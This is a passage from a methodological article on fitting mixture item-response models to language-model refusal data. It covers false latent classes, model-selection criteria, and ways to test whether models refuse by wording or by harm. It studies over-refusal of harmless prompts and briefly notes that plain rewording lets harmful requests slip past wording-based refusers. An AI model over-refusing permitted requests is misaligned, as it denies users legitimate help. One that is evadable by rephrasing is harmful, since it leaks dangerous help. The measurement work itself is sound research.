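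Priors have a strong influence in small samples, so they can also affect the classes. A prior that pulls each prompt's thresholds towards a shared value makes the classes more alike, while independent priors for each class allow more chance differences. Refitting the model with wider and narrower priors shows whether the classes depend on the prior.

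## How many classes there are, and which are false

A fitting program returns as many classes as the analyst requests, and Rost's algorithm produced three classes even from data that followed a single Rasch model. *Module 41 Differential Functioning IV Latent DIF* (2025), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes the usual way to choose the number of classes. The analyst fits models with one class, two classes and so on, keeping the model within each class the same, and picks the number that fits best. If the model within each class is wrong, extra classes can improve the fit by compensating for the error, even when there are no real groups.

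### Penalties for extra classes

An extra class never lowers the highest log-likelihood a model can reach, so analysts subtract something for the extra parameters. If L is the likelihood of the fitted model, d the number of parameters and N the number of respondents, the two most common criteria are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2d

BIC = −2 ln L + d ln N.

Lower values are better. *The Impact of Test and Sample Characteristics on Model Selection* also uses a "consistent" AIC (CAIC), with a penalty of ln N + 1 per parameter, and a sample-size-adjusted BIC (SABIC), with a penalty of ln((N + 2)/24). The penalties per parameter depend heavily on N:

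| Respondents | AIC | BIC | CAIC | SABIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |

With fewer than about 175 respondents, the adjusted BIC penalizes each parameter less than AIC does, so it is a poor choice for most refusal data. The sample size N should be the number of language models rather than the number of answers. In a matrix of 81 models and 398 prompts, counting all 32,238 answers would raise the BIC penalty from 4.4 to 10.4 per parameter.

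### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

The standard likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference in log-likelihood between two models and compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. This works if the smaller model is the larger one with some parameters fixed at values away from the boundaries of their allowed ranges.

A two-class model can reduce to a one-class model in two ways. If the second class has size zero, which is at the edge of the possible range, the data can't determine its thresholds. If both classes have the same thresholds and the same distribution of strictness, the data can't determine the class sizes. Wallin and Huang warn that the chi-square approximation is generally invalid under these conditions.

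The earlier example with three alarming and three plain prompts is the simplest case of this. Its only parameter was the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and the sign of the gap made no difference to the fit. If there is only one class, the best estimate of the gap is exactly zero in about half of all large samples, and the test statistic is then zero too. The correct 5% cutoff is therefore about 2.7, not the 3.8 in the chi-square table. In a full mixture model, the second class can have any size and any thresholds, so it can match whichever unusual rows improve the fit most, and no standard table gives the correct cutoff.

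The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test replaces the table with simulation. The analyst fits a one-class model to the real data, uses it to generate several hundred artificial datasets, and fits one-class and two-class models to each. If adding the second class improves the fit at least as much in 9 of 999 artificial datasets as in the real data, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1%. Wallin and Huang add that the analyst must repeat every selection step on every artificial dataset, because searching only the real data would inflate its improvement relative to the artificial ones.

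### Predicting models left out of the fit

To compute held-out likelihood, the analyst estimates the model from some respondents and calculates the probability it assigns to the others' responses. If a second class only describes quirks of the respondents used for estimation, it won't help predict the others' responses. This method needs neither a penalty nor a reference distribution.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method to compare continuous models with one to four dimensions. They divided 134 language models into five parts, left out each part in turn, and added up the log-likelihoods of the omitted rows. The last column converts these totals into a typical probability per answer:

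| Dimensions | AIC | BIC | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552,807 | 582,104 | −281,521 | 66.0% |
| 2 | 526,926 | 570,869 | −266,803 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 514,439 | 573,025 | −260,009 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 509,751 | 582,976 | −257,724 | 68.4% |

AIC improves with every added dimension, but BIC stops improving after two. Most of the held-out gain comes from the second dimension. A gain of 14,718 log-likelihood units, spread over about 677,000 answers, raises the typical probability of an answer by only 1.4 percentage points.

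For refusal strategies, the analyst should leave out whole rows, each containing all of one language model's answers, to test whether a new language model will fall into one of the known classes. Stewart and colleagues hid individual answers, which tests how well a statistical model fills gaps for language models already in the data. The analyst should also leave out the language model's close relatives, since a Qwen model is easy to predict from a dozen other Qwen models.

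### How well the criteria do in simulations

Simulations generally support BIC over AIC for mixture models of test answers. *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Mixed Polytomous Item Response Models* summarizes Cho's extensive simulations of answers in ordered categories. BIC found the right number of classes under most conditions and CAIC was slightly less accurate, while AIC often chose too many classes, especially in larger samples. Li, Cohen, Kim and Cho (2009) compared five criteria for mixture Rasch models and their extensions, using right-or-wrong answers, and reached a similar conclusion. *Metric Identification in Mixture IRT Models* (Choi, 2014) also found that AIC chose the correct model less often in the larger sample.

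AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter at every sample size, so its chance of accepting an unneeded class never disappears. BIC's penalty grows with the sample, so its chance of making this error shrinks towards zero.

These results apply only partly to refusal data, because the simulations use far more respondents. *An Evaluation of Fit Indices Used in Model Selection*, for example, compares ten criteria with 2,500 or 5,000 respondents. With 81, the main danger with BIC is that it misses real classes. In a crossed set with ten prompts of each kind and the two classes from the four-prompt example, a typical respondent adds about 1.6 to the log-likelihood advantage of two classes over one, so 81 respondents add about 130. Rost's model needs 78 extra parameters for the second class, so the log-likelihood must improve by 171 for BIC to favor two classes. The extra parameters will also fit some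 chance variation, which makes the outcome close, but BIC could easily reject two real and quite different classes. The nine-parameter model needs only five extra parameters for its second class, so an improvement of 11 is enough.

### Prompts that differ in sharpness

When prompts differ in sharpness, strict and lenient respondents from a single population can look like two classes.

To see how, suppose that there is one class and that every prompt has a threshold of 0. The harmless, alarming prompts have a sharpness of 1.5 and the harmful, plain ones a sharpness of 0.5. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of refusal equal sharpness times (θ − δ), which gives:

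| Strictness | Refusal, harmless and alarming | Refusal, harmful and plain | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 95% | 73% | +2 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −2 | 5% | 27% | −2 |

The strict respondents seem to react more to wording and the lenient ones more to harm. The gaps of +2 and −2 are the same as those of the two classes in the four-prompt example, although everyone here follows the same rule. A mixture Rasch model can't let sharpness vary, so it will tend to put the strict respondents in one class and the lenient ones in another.

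Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, simulated answers from a two-parameter model with one class and found that the mixture Rasch model needed more than one class to fit them. They had begun to suspect spurious classes after fitting the mixture Rasch model to a statewide test whose items were known to follow a three-parameter model. The classes in the real test had a plausible explanation, which shows that being able to interpret a class is weak evidence that it exists.

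The third parameter in such a model is a floor, a minimum probability of scoring 1 however low the respondent's level. On exams it represents guessing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight benchmarks and found that adding a floor improved AIC only on HarmBench. They suggest that lenient judging of some items may be the cause. A floor distorts thresholds most for lenient respondents. With a floor of 20%, a respondent 4 logits below a prompt's threshold scores 1 about 21% of the time instead of 2%, so the threshold appears 2.7 logits lower than it is. The same floor makes almost no difference for very strict respondents.

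Comparing respondents with similar totals can distinguish real classes from differences in sharpness. In the table above, the profile changes only with strictness. Two real strategies would produce opposite profiles among respondents that refuse equally often.

### The Rasch model or the two-parameter model?

AIC and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal sharpness on all eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks, but BIC favored it on seven. The likelihood-ratio test is valid here because both models have one class and equal sharpness is an ordinary restriction.

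The disagreement is only about how much improvement each extra parameter must bring. Working backwards from the published AIC differences gives the drop in −2 ln L for each added sharpness value:

| Benchmark | Extra parameters | Improvement per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Health-ORSC | 199 | 5.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 437 | 4.5 |
| HarmBench | 295 | 4.1 |
| AdvBench | 519 | 3.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 801 | 3.1 |
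| AHB | 675 | 2.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,317 | 2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 816 | 2.6 |

If all prompts were equally sharp, chance alone would produce an improvement of about 1 per parameter. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than that, and over hundreds of parameters even 2.6 per parameter is overwhelming evidence that it is (p is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ on every benchmark). AIC requires an improvement of more than 2 per parameter. BIC requires more than ln 170, or about 5.1, which only Health-ORSC reaches.

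BIC therefore doesn't support the idea that safety prompts are equally sharp. Its result would change with more respondents, because the improvement beyond chance grows in proportion to their number, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 unrelated language models, the improvement on TruthfulQA would be about 10 per parameter, above the BIC penalty of 6.9.

An analyst who reads the BIC result as permission to use a Rasch model within each class takes a risk, since the neglected differences in sharpness can return as classes. The risk depends on how many parameters a class needs. For 40 prompts and normally distributed strictness, the main candidates are:

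| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One class, equal sharpness | 41 |
| One class, separate sharpness | 80 |
| Two classes, equal sharpness | 83 |
| Two classes, separate sharpness shared by both classes | 122 |

The second and third models have nearly the same number of parameters, so their log-likelihoods are almost directly comparable. If two classes fit better than one Rasch class but worse than the one-class model with separate sharpness, the classes are probably false. If a second class still improves the fit after each prompt has its own sharpness, differences in sharpness can't fully explain the classes. Any study of refusal strategies should therefore also test a mixture two-parameter model, with priors on sharpness to keep it stable.

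At the sample sizes of current safety studies, BIC would probably reject a full set of false thresholds anyway, because they add about as many parameters as separate sharpness values and only approximate their effect. False classes are more likely to get through in models with few parameters. A second class adds only five parameters to the nine-parameter model, so even a modest difference in sharpness between the kinds of prompt could improve the fit enough for BIC to favor it. That model should be compared with a one-class model that has a separate sharpness for each of the four kinds, which adds just three parameters to the one-class version.

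### Strictness with two humps

Even if a Rasch model with a single set of thresholds fits perfectly, a wrong assumption about the distribution of strictness can create false classes. The probability that a respondent belongs to a class depends partly on how common its total score is in that class. If many language models refuse rarely, many refuse often, and few are in between, an analyst who assumes that strictness has a single peak within each class will need two classes to reproduce the totals.

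Frick, Strobl and Zeileis (2014), in *Rasch Mixture Models for DIF Detection*, measured how often this happens. They simulated tests with 20 items and 500 respondents, half from a weaker and half from a stronger group, with the same item difficulties for everyone. They generated 500 datasets for each condition, fitted one to three classes, and chose between them by BIC. They compared three ways of describing the totals:

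- The saturated version, from Rost's original model, estimates the share of every total in every class.
- The mean-variance version uses two numbers per class and can describe only distributions with a single hump or a U shape.
- The restricted version uses the same distribution of totals for all classes.

The mean-variance version found false classes in 26% of the datasets when the groups were 2.4 logits apart and in 50% when they were 3.6 apart, with a maximum of 53%. These classes separated weak from strong respondents. The restricted version was wrong in at most 0.2% of the datasets. It works because P(r | g) is the same for every class and cancels out of the membership probabilities, so only the choice of items matters.

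In the same simulations, Frick and colleagues made one easy item harder and one hard item easier for half the respondents. When the groups did not differ in ability, the restricted and mean-variance versions rarely detected the shift until it reached about 3 logits, and detected it almost every time at 4. The saturated version detected a 4-logit shift in only about 30% of the datasets, because each extra class required 18 more parameters for the total scores alone. Two refusal strategies would shift the difficulty of many prompts at once, so smaller shifts may be detectable, but most refusal studies have far fewer than 500 respondents.

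The restricted version seems the best starting point for refusal data, because total scores could easily have two humps when the matrix combines heavily safety-trained language models with others that had little such training. But this version ignores useful evidence when the strategies also differ in strictness. For example, if models that refuse based on wording are stricter on average, a high total is some evidence of wording-based refusal.

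Models that assume normally distributed strictness can also produce false classes when that assumption is wrong. Sen (2014), in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, generated one-class data and found that the mixture Rasch model produced extra classes when the distribution had two humps, and even when it was flat. Mixture models with separate sharpness values were more robust, which is another reason to fit one.

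Wallin and Huang suggest comparing three models to find out what an extra class contributes. The first has one class with normally distributed strictness. The second has several distributions of strictness but a single set of thresholds, which amounts to one class with a more flexible distribution. The third lets some thresholds differ between classes. An improvement from the first to the second is not evidence of different refusal strategies, so the relevant test is whether the third improves on the second.

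### Prompts and language models that go together

Answers that depend on one another can also create classes. In *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence*, Jin and Jeon (2018) point out that items on real tests often share content or wording, as when several questions are about the same reading passage, and that respondents may also depend on one another, for example when students share answers.

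Several rewordings of a single request can be enough to create a class in refusal data. Suppose a set of 40 prompts contains five versions of one request. Half of 100 respondents refuse all five and half answer all five, for reasons unrelated to strictness or to any other prompt. A one-class model gives each respondent's answers to the five versions a probability of about 1/32, whereas a two-class model can give them a probability of 1/2. The second class therefore raises the log-likelihood by about 100 × ln 16, or 277. Under BIC, the 78 extra parameters of Rost's model require a gain of only 180, so an analyst using BIC would accept a class based on a single request. The analyst could detect the problem in the threshold profile, because the two classes would differ only on those five prompts.

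Related respondents also exaggerate the evidence for extra classes. Suppose that a second class improves −2 ln L by 200 in a matrix of 50 unrelated language models, purely by chance. The BIC penalty for the second class is 78 × ln 50, or 305, so BIC selects one class. If the analyst adds a near-copy of every model, the improvement doubles to 400 but the penalty rises only to 359, so BIC selects two classes without any new information. Fitting only one model from each family avoids this if the families are known, but they may not be, for instance if one developer trained its model on another's answers.

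Researchers can use Jin and Jeon's method to look for both kinds of dependence without knowing the groups beforehand. It places respondents and items on a map so that those with similar patterns are close together. A tight cluster of prompts or language models on the map would be a warning of dependence before any mixture model is fitted.

Lee (2012), in *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models*, found that missing answers can also produce false classes. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, 35 of the 169 language models that had answered every benchmark lacked a valid score on at least one item because the judge had failed. Such gaps are a problem if judges fail mostly on one kind of reply, such as very harmful ones, because which scores are missing then depends on how the respondent behaves.

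### Two classes or a continuum

A multidimensional model traces irregularities to the characteristics of the items, while a mixture model traces the same irregularities to groups of respondents (Jang, 2016, *A Multidimensional and Mixture Random Item Model for Multidimensional Data Analysis*).

Rijmen and De Boeck's simulations showed that a mixture Rasch model can fit classes to respondents that vary continuously. Jang, Kim and Cohen (2018), in *The Impact of Multidimensionality on Extraction of Latent Classes*, simulated answers that depended on two continuous traits and fitted models with one to five classes. They tended to find more classes than traits, particularly when the items related to the traits in complicated ways. Three classes of language models could therefore come from two continuous tendencies.

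In the earlier example with 100 respondents, the two explanations fit equally well. Each respondent refused three of six prompts, and 42 of them refused all three prompts of one kind. Two equally large classes with gaps of +2 and −2 logits fit these data exactly. So does a population without classes in which the gap varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Each model has one parameter and a log-likelihood of −137.3. More respondents with the same proportions would not distinguish them.

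More prompts of each kind would help, because they show each respondent's balance more precisely. Suppose that there are ten alarming and ten plain prompts and that a respondent refuses ten of the 20. The two populations then predict different splits between the two kinds:

| Split of the ten refusals | Two classes | Continuous spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 or 6–4 | 17% | 34% |
| 7–3 or 8–2 | 69% | 41% |
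| 9–1 or 10–0 | 14% | 25% |

The population with two classes has few respondents near the middle, half as many as the continuous one, and it also has fewer extreme cases. If the classes are real, each respondent adds about 0.15 to the class model's log-likelihood advantage over the best-fitting normal distribution. Twenty respondents would give an advantage of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, and 100 would give 15. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the respondents are unrelated and that all members of a class have exactly the same balance. If the balance also varies within each class, more respondents fall near the middle and the two populations are harder to tell apart.

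Language models can answer the same prompt repeatedly, which allows a more direct check for classes. An analyst can estimate the gap between the two kinds of prompt separately for each language model and plot the results, without fitting any classes first. With ten prompts of each kind, ten answers to each prompt and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, each language model's gap has a standard error of about 0.3 logits, compared with about 1 if there is only one answer per prompt. Two clusters around +2 and −2 would be visible on the plot. Unusual responses to individual prompts add uncertainty that repetition can't remove, so it's better to add prompts than to collect a hundred answers to each.

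However, a plot of 20 families can show two clusters by chance, so the next step is to check other families. If the classes are real, most models from those families should land near one of the two clusters, whereas on a continuum many would land between them. The analyst can quantify this by comparing the held-out likelihoods of a two-class model and a continuous model of similar size, such as the two nine-parameter models described earlier.

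Fit alone is sometimes not enough to choose between different kinds of model, even with large samples. *A Comparison of Latent Class Analysis and the Mixture Rasch Model* applied both methods to mathematics answers from TIMSS 2011, an international school assessment. The two models fitted similarly well and led to similar interpretations, so the results did not show whether students differ only by group or also in ability within each group.

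### A simulation test for false classes

The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test compares two classes with one ordinary Rasch class. If sharpness varies between prompts, the test will correctly reject the ordinary Rasch class, but for a reason unrelated to refusal strategies. A more useful test generates the artificial data from a stronger one-class rival:

1. Fit a one-class two-parameter model to the real matrix, and separately a model with two continuous dimensions.
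2. Use each fitted model to generate several hundred artificial matrices with the same number of respondents and prompts as the real one. Leave the same cells empty, and give related language models similar values.
3. Fit one-class and two-class mixture Rasch models to every artificial matrix, with the same number of random starts and the same criterion as for the real data.
4. Count how often two classes win, and record by how much.

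None of the artificial matrices contains classes, so every win for two classes is a false alarm. If two classes win in 60% of them, a win on the real data is very weak evidence of classes. The analyst can still check whether the real win is unusually large. If two classes improve BIC by 90 on the real data and by at least that much in only 2 of 500 artificial matrices, the class-free model that generated those matrices is unlikely to explain the result by itself. With 200 matrices, a true false-alarm rate of 5% can be estimated to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

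The test is reliable only if the rival model is realistic. Without priors, the two-parameter model exaggerates differences in sharpness, so the artificial data will produce too many false classes and the test will be too severe. Strong priors have the opposite effect. Strictness also needs a realistic distribution. If it is drawn from a normal distribution when the real totals have two peaks, the artificial data will lack one of the main causes of false classes. A sensible check is to repeat the test with several priors and with a distribution of strictness estimated from the real data.

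The same program can measure how often the method finds classes that exist. The analyst generates matrices from a two-class model with a difference worth detecting, such as gaps of +2 and −2 logits between the two middle kinds of prompt. If the method selects two classes in 80% of these matrices and in 40% of the one-class ones, selecting two classes on the real data only doubles the odds that there are two rather than one. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 40%, the same result would multiply the odds by 40. If the method selects two classes in only 10% of the matrices that contain them, finding a single class in real data does not show that language models share one refusal strategy.

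## From a statistical class to a refusal strategy

If two classes remain after every test for false classes, two threshold profiles describe the refusals better than one, but the fit doesn't explain why the profiles differ. Wallin and Huang point out that different response processes could produce the same classes, and that identifying what a class represents requires information from outside the answers. Psychologists faced this problem in research on a children's task, but they already knew the likely strategies.

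### Children's rules on the balance scale

In the balance-scale task, a child sees a beam with equally heavy blocks on both sides of its center and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the center and compare the products. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe four rules that the psychologist Robert Siegler identified after interviewing children:

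- Rule I: compare only the numbers of blocks.
- Rule II: compare the distances too, but only when the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: consider both, and guess when they point to different sides.
- Rule IV: multiply.

Siegler then designed items on which the rules lead to different answers. Suppose there are four blocks two steps to the left of the center and one block six steps to the right. The left side goes down, because 8 is more than 6. Children who use Rule I also predict this, but only because there are more blocks on the left. Children who add number and distance predict the opposite, because 6 is less than 7. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the percentage of correct answers to expect from each rule, including this addition rule:

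| Type of item | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers differ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the distances differ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Side with more blocks goes down, adding misleads | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Side with greater distance goes down, adding works | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Side with greater distance goes down, adding misleads | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

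Siegler assigned children to a rule if their answers matched it closely enough, but the cutoff was arbitrary. Latent class analysis instead estimates from the data how many rules there are and how often the children using them make mistakes. Some critics preferred Siegler's method. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen replied in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that Siegler's method is similar to a very restricted form of latent class analysis.

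Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, analyzed the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Only some of the classes they found matched Siegler's rules. No class used the correct rule, and the rules of pupils in the transitional period were hard to identify. They also analyzed answers from a simulated neural network that another researcher had built to model how children learn the task. The latent class models did not fit these answers, and they took this as a sign that the network did not follow rules. Latent class models could also fail to fit refusal data from language models.

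*The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (Jansen and van der Maas, 2002) reports a larger study of 905 participants aged 5 to 19, in which some used their rule consistently and others did not. Hofman and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 779 of the children and found nine classes. Six had a clear interpretation, including Rule I, Rule II, the addition rule and Rule IV. Children in the Rule I class belonged to it with an average probability of 0.95, but the averages for the other five interpretable classes were only 0.65 to 0.77. The remaining three matched no clear rule, and Rule III, which involves guessing, did not appear as a distinct class.

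Hofman and colleagues also analyzed an online version of the task, in which children had 20 seconds per item, received immediate feedback and earned rewards for correct answers. The answers of 566 children produced four classes, none of which matched a known rule. These children were generally younger and most had practiced the task, so the study can't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that a strategy may depend on test conditions as well as on the respondent. A study of refusals should therefore check whether the same classes appear under a different system prompt.

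### Predicting the thresholds

A class should be called "wording-based" only if alarming wording predicts which prompts its members refuse. To test this, people can rate every prompt for harm and for alarming wording without seeing the models' answers. The analyst then checks how well the two ratings predict the difference between the classes' thresholds for each prompt.

Even perfect ratings would leave some of the variation unexplained. In a crossed set based on the four-prompt example, the true differences are 0, −2, +2 and 0, so their variance is 2. With 40 members per class, the standard error of 0.5 calculated earlier adds 0.25 to that variance. Perfect ratings would therefore explain about 89% of the variation (2 / 2.25). If the ratings explain only 20%, something else, such as topic, probably separates the classes.

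This check requires a model that estimates a separate threshold for every prompt in each class. The nine-parameter model calculates its thresholds from the codes for wording and harm, so those codes would predict the thresholds perfectly even if the classes had a different cause.

Prompts that the ratings predict badly may point to a strategy that nobody listed. The addition rule, for example, was not one of Siegler's four rules. Researchers could detect it only because adding gives the right answer on some conflict items and the wrong one on others.

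### Membership on new prompts

A strategy should carry over to prompts that the analyst didn't use to find the classes. Jansen and colleagues report that children who used Rule I or an addition-like rule kept using it across different parts of the balance-scale test, while children who used Rule II sometimes switched to Rule III.

For refusals, the analyst could prepare two new sets, each with five harmless prompts in alarming words and five harmful prompts in plain words, and use each set separately to assign every language model to a class. For the two classes in the four-prompt example and a strictness of 0, assignments from each set would be correct about 93% of the time. The two assignments should therefore agree for about 88% of the language models, compared with 50% if membership were random. Agreement would also be high if the language models varied continuously in a stable way, so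 this check can't replace the comparison with a continuous model.

New prompts are better than prompts from a published benchmark, because developers may have trained their models on the published ones. Zeileis found a similar effect in the Innsbruck mathematics exam. Both exam groups got the same kind of problem, but with different stories. Students found it much easier with the story from the previous semester's exam, possibly because they had practiced with that exam. A class of language models that rarely over-refuse the XSTest prompts might likewise consist of models that were trained on XSTest.

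### Rewording harmless prompts

If a class is wording-based, its members should refuse a harmless prompt much less often once the alarming word is gone. Changing "How do I kill a Python process?" to "How do I stop a Python process?" leaves the request the same. In the four-prompt example, the edit turns a harmless, alarming prompt into a harmless, plain one, with these expected effects:

| Respondent | Refusal before | Refusal after | Fall in percentage points | Fall in logits |
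|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-based, strictness 0 | 73% | 12% | 61 | 3 |
| Harm-based, strictness 0 | 27% | 12% | 15 | 1 |
| Wording-based, strictness −2 | 27% | 2% | 25 | 3 |
| Harm-based, strictness +2 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 1 |

The classes should be compared in logits, because in percentage points a lenient respondent that judges requests by wording looks almost the same as a strict one that judges them by harm, even though the word has three times as much weight for the first.

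The analyst should assign models to classes using different prompts from the ones reworded for the test. A model that is in the wording-based class partly because it happened to refuse certain prompts will probably refuse them less often the next time, even if they aren't reworded. People should also confirm that the original and reworded prompts ask for the same thing.

This check should count the most because it changes the wording but not what is requested. If a class fails it, a neutral name such as "class 1" is safer than "wording-based".

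### Measurements inside open models

The internal measurements described earlier can help distinguish a model that misjudges a harmless request from one that refuses it for another reason. Zhao and colleagues calculate a score from the activations h at a given point in the prompt:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests),

where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful requests. When a wording-based model refuses a harmless prompt, the score should be negative at the end of the request and positive just before the reply. When a harm-based model refuses one, the score should more often be positive already at the end of the request, because the model has probably mistaken the request for a harmful one.

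Zhao and colleagues averaged the score over all the harmless prompts a model refused. They caution that zero may not be the right cutoff, because the two groups of activations probably overlap. An analyst would need to compare the average scores of models in the two classes, which is possible only if both classes contain open models. Mishra and colleagues have doubts about this score, so agreement with it is only modest support for a class.

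A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the class is wrong. Jansen and colleagues reported that children who used Rule II took longer than expected on items where number and distance conflicted, although under that rule they should ignore distance there. The researchers concluded that these children pay more attention to distance than Siegler had thought, and revised the description of the rule.

### Developers, judges and set-ups

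If every member of a class comes from one developer, the class may reflect a refusal strategy produced by that developer's training, or something else the models share, such as a filter. The case for a strategy is stronger if the class includes models from several developers, or if models from the same developer fall into different classes and react differently to rewording. Researchers could also train two copies of an open model on different forms of refusal, as Kim and Kim did, and predict which class each copy will join.

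To rule out the judge as the cause, the analyst can rescore the replies with a different judge, have people label a sample from each class, and refit the model. If many language models change class, the original classes probably reflect how the judge scores certain replies.

Prompt formatting can also affect refusals. When Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed formatting that follows the user's request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. A few respondents tested with faulty formatting could therefore form a separate latent class.

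### What to report about each class

For each language model, a study should report the probability of belonging to each class, not just the most likely class. Wallin and Huang warn that treating assigned classes as known groups discards the uncertainty and can distort later comparisons. Suppose two equally large classes refuse a new prompt 73% and 27% of the time, but 12% of the models assigned to each class actually belong to the other. The difference in refusal rates between the assigned groups will then be 35 points instead of 46. It is also useful to report the average membership probability of the models assigned to each class. If ten models are assigned to a class with an average of 0.65, three or four of them probably don't belong there.

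Researchers should report each strictness estimate with the class it assumes, and should rank members of different classes together only if the classes' scales are linked.

For each prompt on which the classes differ, the study should report the threshold difference, its standard error and the resulting difference in refusal rates at a stated strictness. The same 2-logit difference can produce a large or small gap in refusal rates, depending on strictness. On the harmless but alarming prompt, the two classes refuse 73% and 27% of the time at strictness 0, but 99% and 95% at strictness 4.

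### Linking the scales

To compare strictness across classes, the analyst needs anchors, which are prompts that have the same threshold in every class. Aligning the classes' scales at these prompts puts all respondents on one scale. But the answers alone can't show which prompts can serve as anchors, because the zero point of each class's scale is arbitrary.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, respondent C was wording-based with strictness 0, and D was harm-based with strictness 0.5. Keeping the wording-based scale fixed, each of the four prompts as an anchor gives the following result:

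| Anchor | Strictness of C | Strictness of D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, alarming | 0 | −1.5 |
| Harmful, plain | 0 | 2.5 |

All four versions fit the answers equally well. Two of them agree that D is stricter by half a logit, but agreement between anchors isn't proof either. As Wallin and Huang note, two items can stay the same distance apart in both groups because both have shifted by the same amount. If the wording-based class were simply more ready to refuse these two kinds of prompt, the shared result would be wrong.

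The justification therefore has to come from the content of the prompts or from other studies. Zeileis used the content of the questions to choose an anchor for comparing the two exam groups. Nearly all the other questions seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups when the first question was the anchor, but only three differed substantially when the tenth was. Zeileis preferred the tenth because it asked both groups to solve the same kind of system of three equations, with only the coefficients changed. A statistical method for choosing anchors selected a different question but led to much the same conclusions.

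Everyday requests seem suitable as anchors because neither alarming words nor harm gives a model a reason to refuse them, but they provide little information if models almost never refuse them. With 40 members per class, ten prompts with a refusal rate of 1% would link the scales with a standard error of about 0.7 logits, compared with about 0.14 for ten prompts with a refusal rate of 50%. Models might refuse prompts that are moderately alarming and moderately harmful about half the time, but these prompts have equal thresholds only if the two classes' weights mirror each other, as in the example. Using them as anchors would assume part of what the study is meant to find out.

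A common scale isn't justified if there is no convincing reason to assume that any prompt has equal thresholds across classes, or if reasonable anchors lead to different rankings. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting such disagreement instead of choosing the best-fitting version. The study can still compare respondents from different classes by their predicted refusal rates on particular prompts, which don't depend on the anchor. C would refuse the harmless, alarming prompt 73% of the time and D 38%. For the harmful, plain prompt, the rates would be 27% for C and 82% for D.

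### Would two refusal rates be enough?

If predicted refusal rates are what matters, it may be simpler to report only how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. These two rates require no latent classes, no anchors and far fewer respondents. They can also reveal some differences in strategy. With equal numbers of the four kinds of prompt, a wording-based respondent with strictness 0 refuses 57% of harmful requests and 43% of harmless ones, while a harm-based respondent with the same strictness refuses 81% and 19%.

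But different strategies can also produce the same two rates. In the next table, E is the wording-based respondent, while F ignores wording and reacts only weakly to harm:

| | Harmful, alarming | Harmful, plain | All harmful | Harmless, alarming | Harmless, plain | All harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 88% | 27% | 57% | 73% | 12% | 43% |
| F | 57% | 57% | 57% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

The pair of rates correctly describes how often each respondent fails on this mix of prompts, but it doesn't predict what happens when the mix changes. If only one in twenty harmless requests contains alarming words, E refuses 15% of harmless requests and F still refuses 43%. If all of them contain such words, as might happen in a service for emergency doctors, E refuses 73%. E is also easier for a user to get around. Putting a harmful request in plain words lowers E's refusal rate from 88% to 27% but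 doesn't change F's.

Reporting all four rates would solve this problem without a mixture model, and is usually the better choice for a single language model. A mixture model becomes useful for questions about many language models, such as whether they fall into groups, how large the groups are and which group a new model probably belongs to. It can also combine evidence from language models that answered different prompts, whose raw rates are not directly comparable. Even then, a study should publish the four rates alongside the classes, so that readers who doubt the classes can still use the results.
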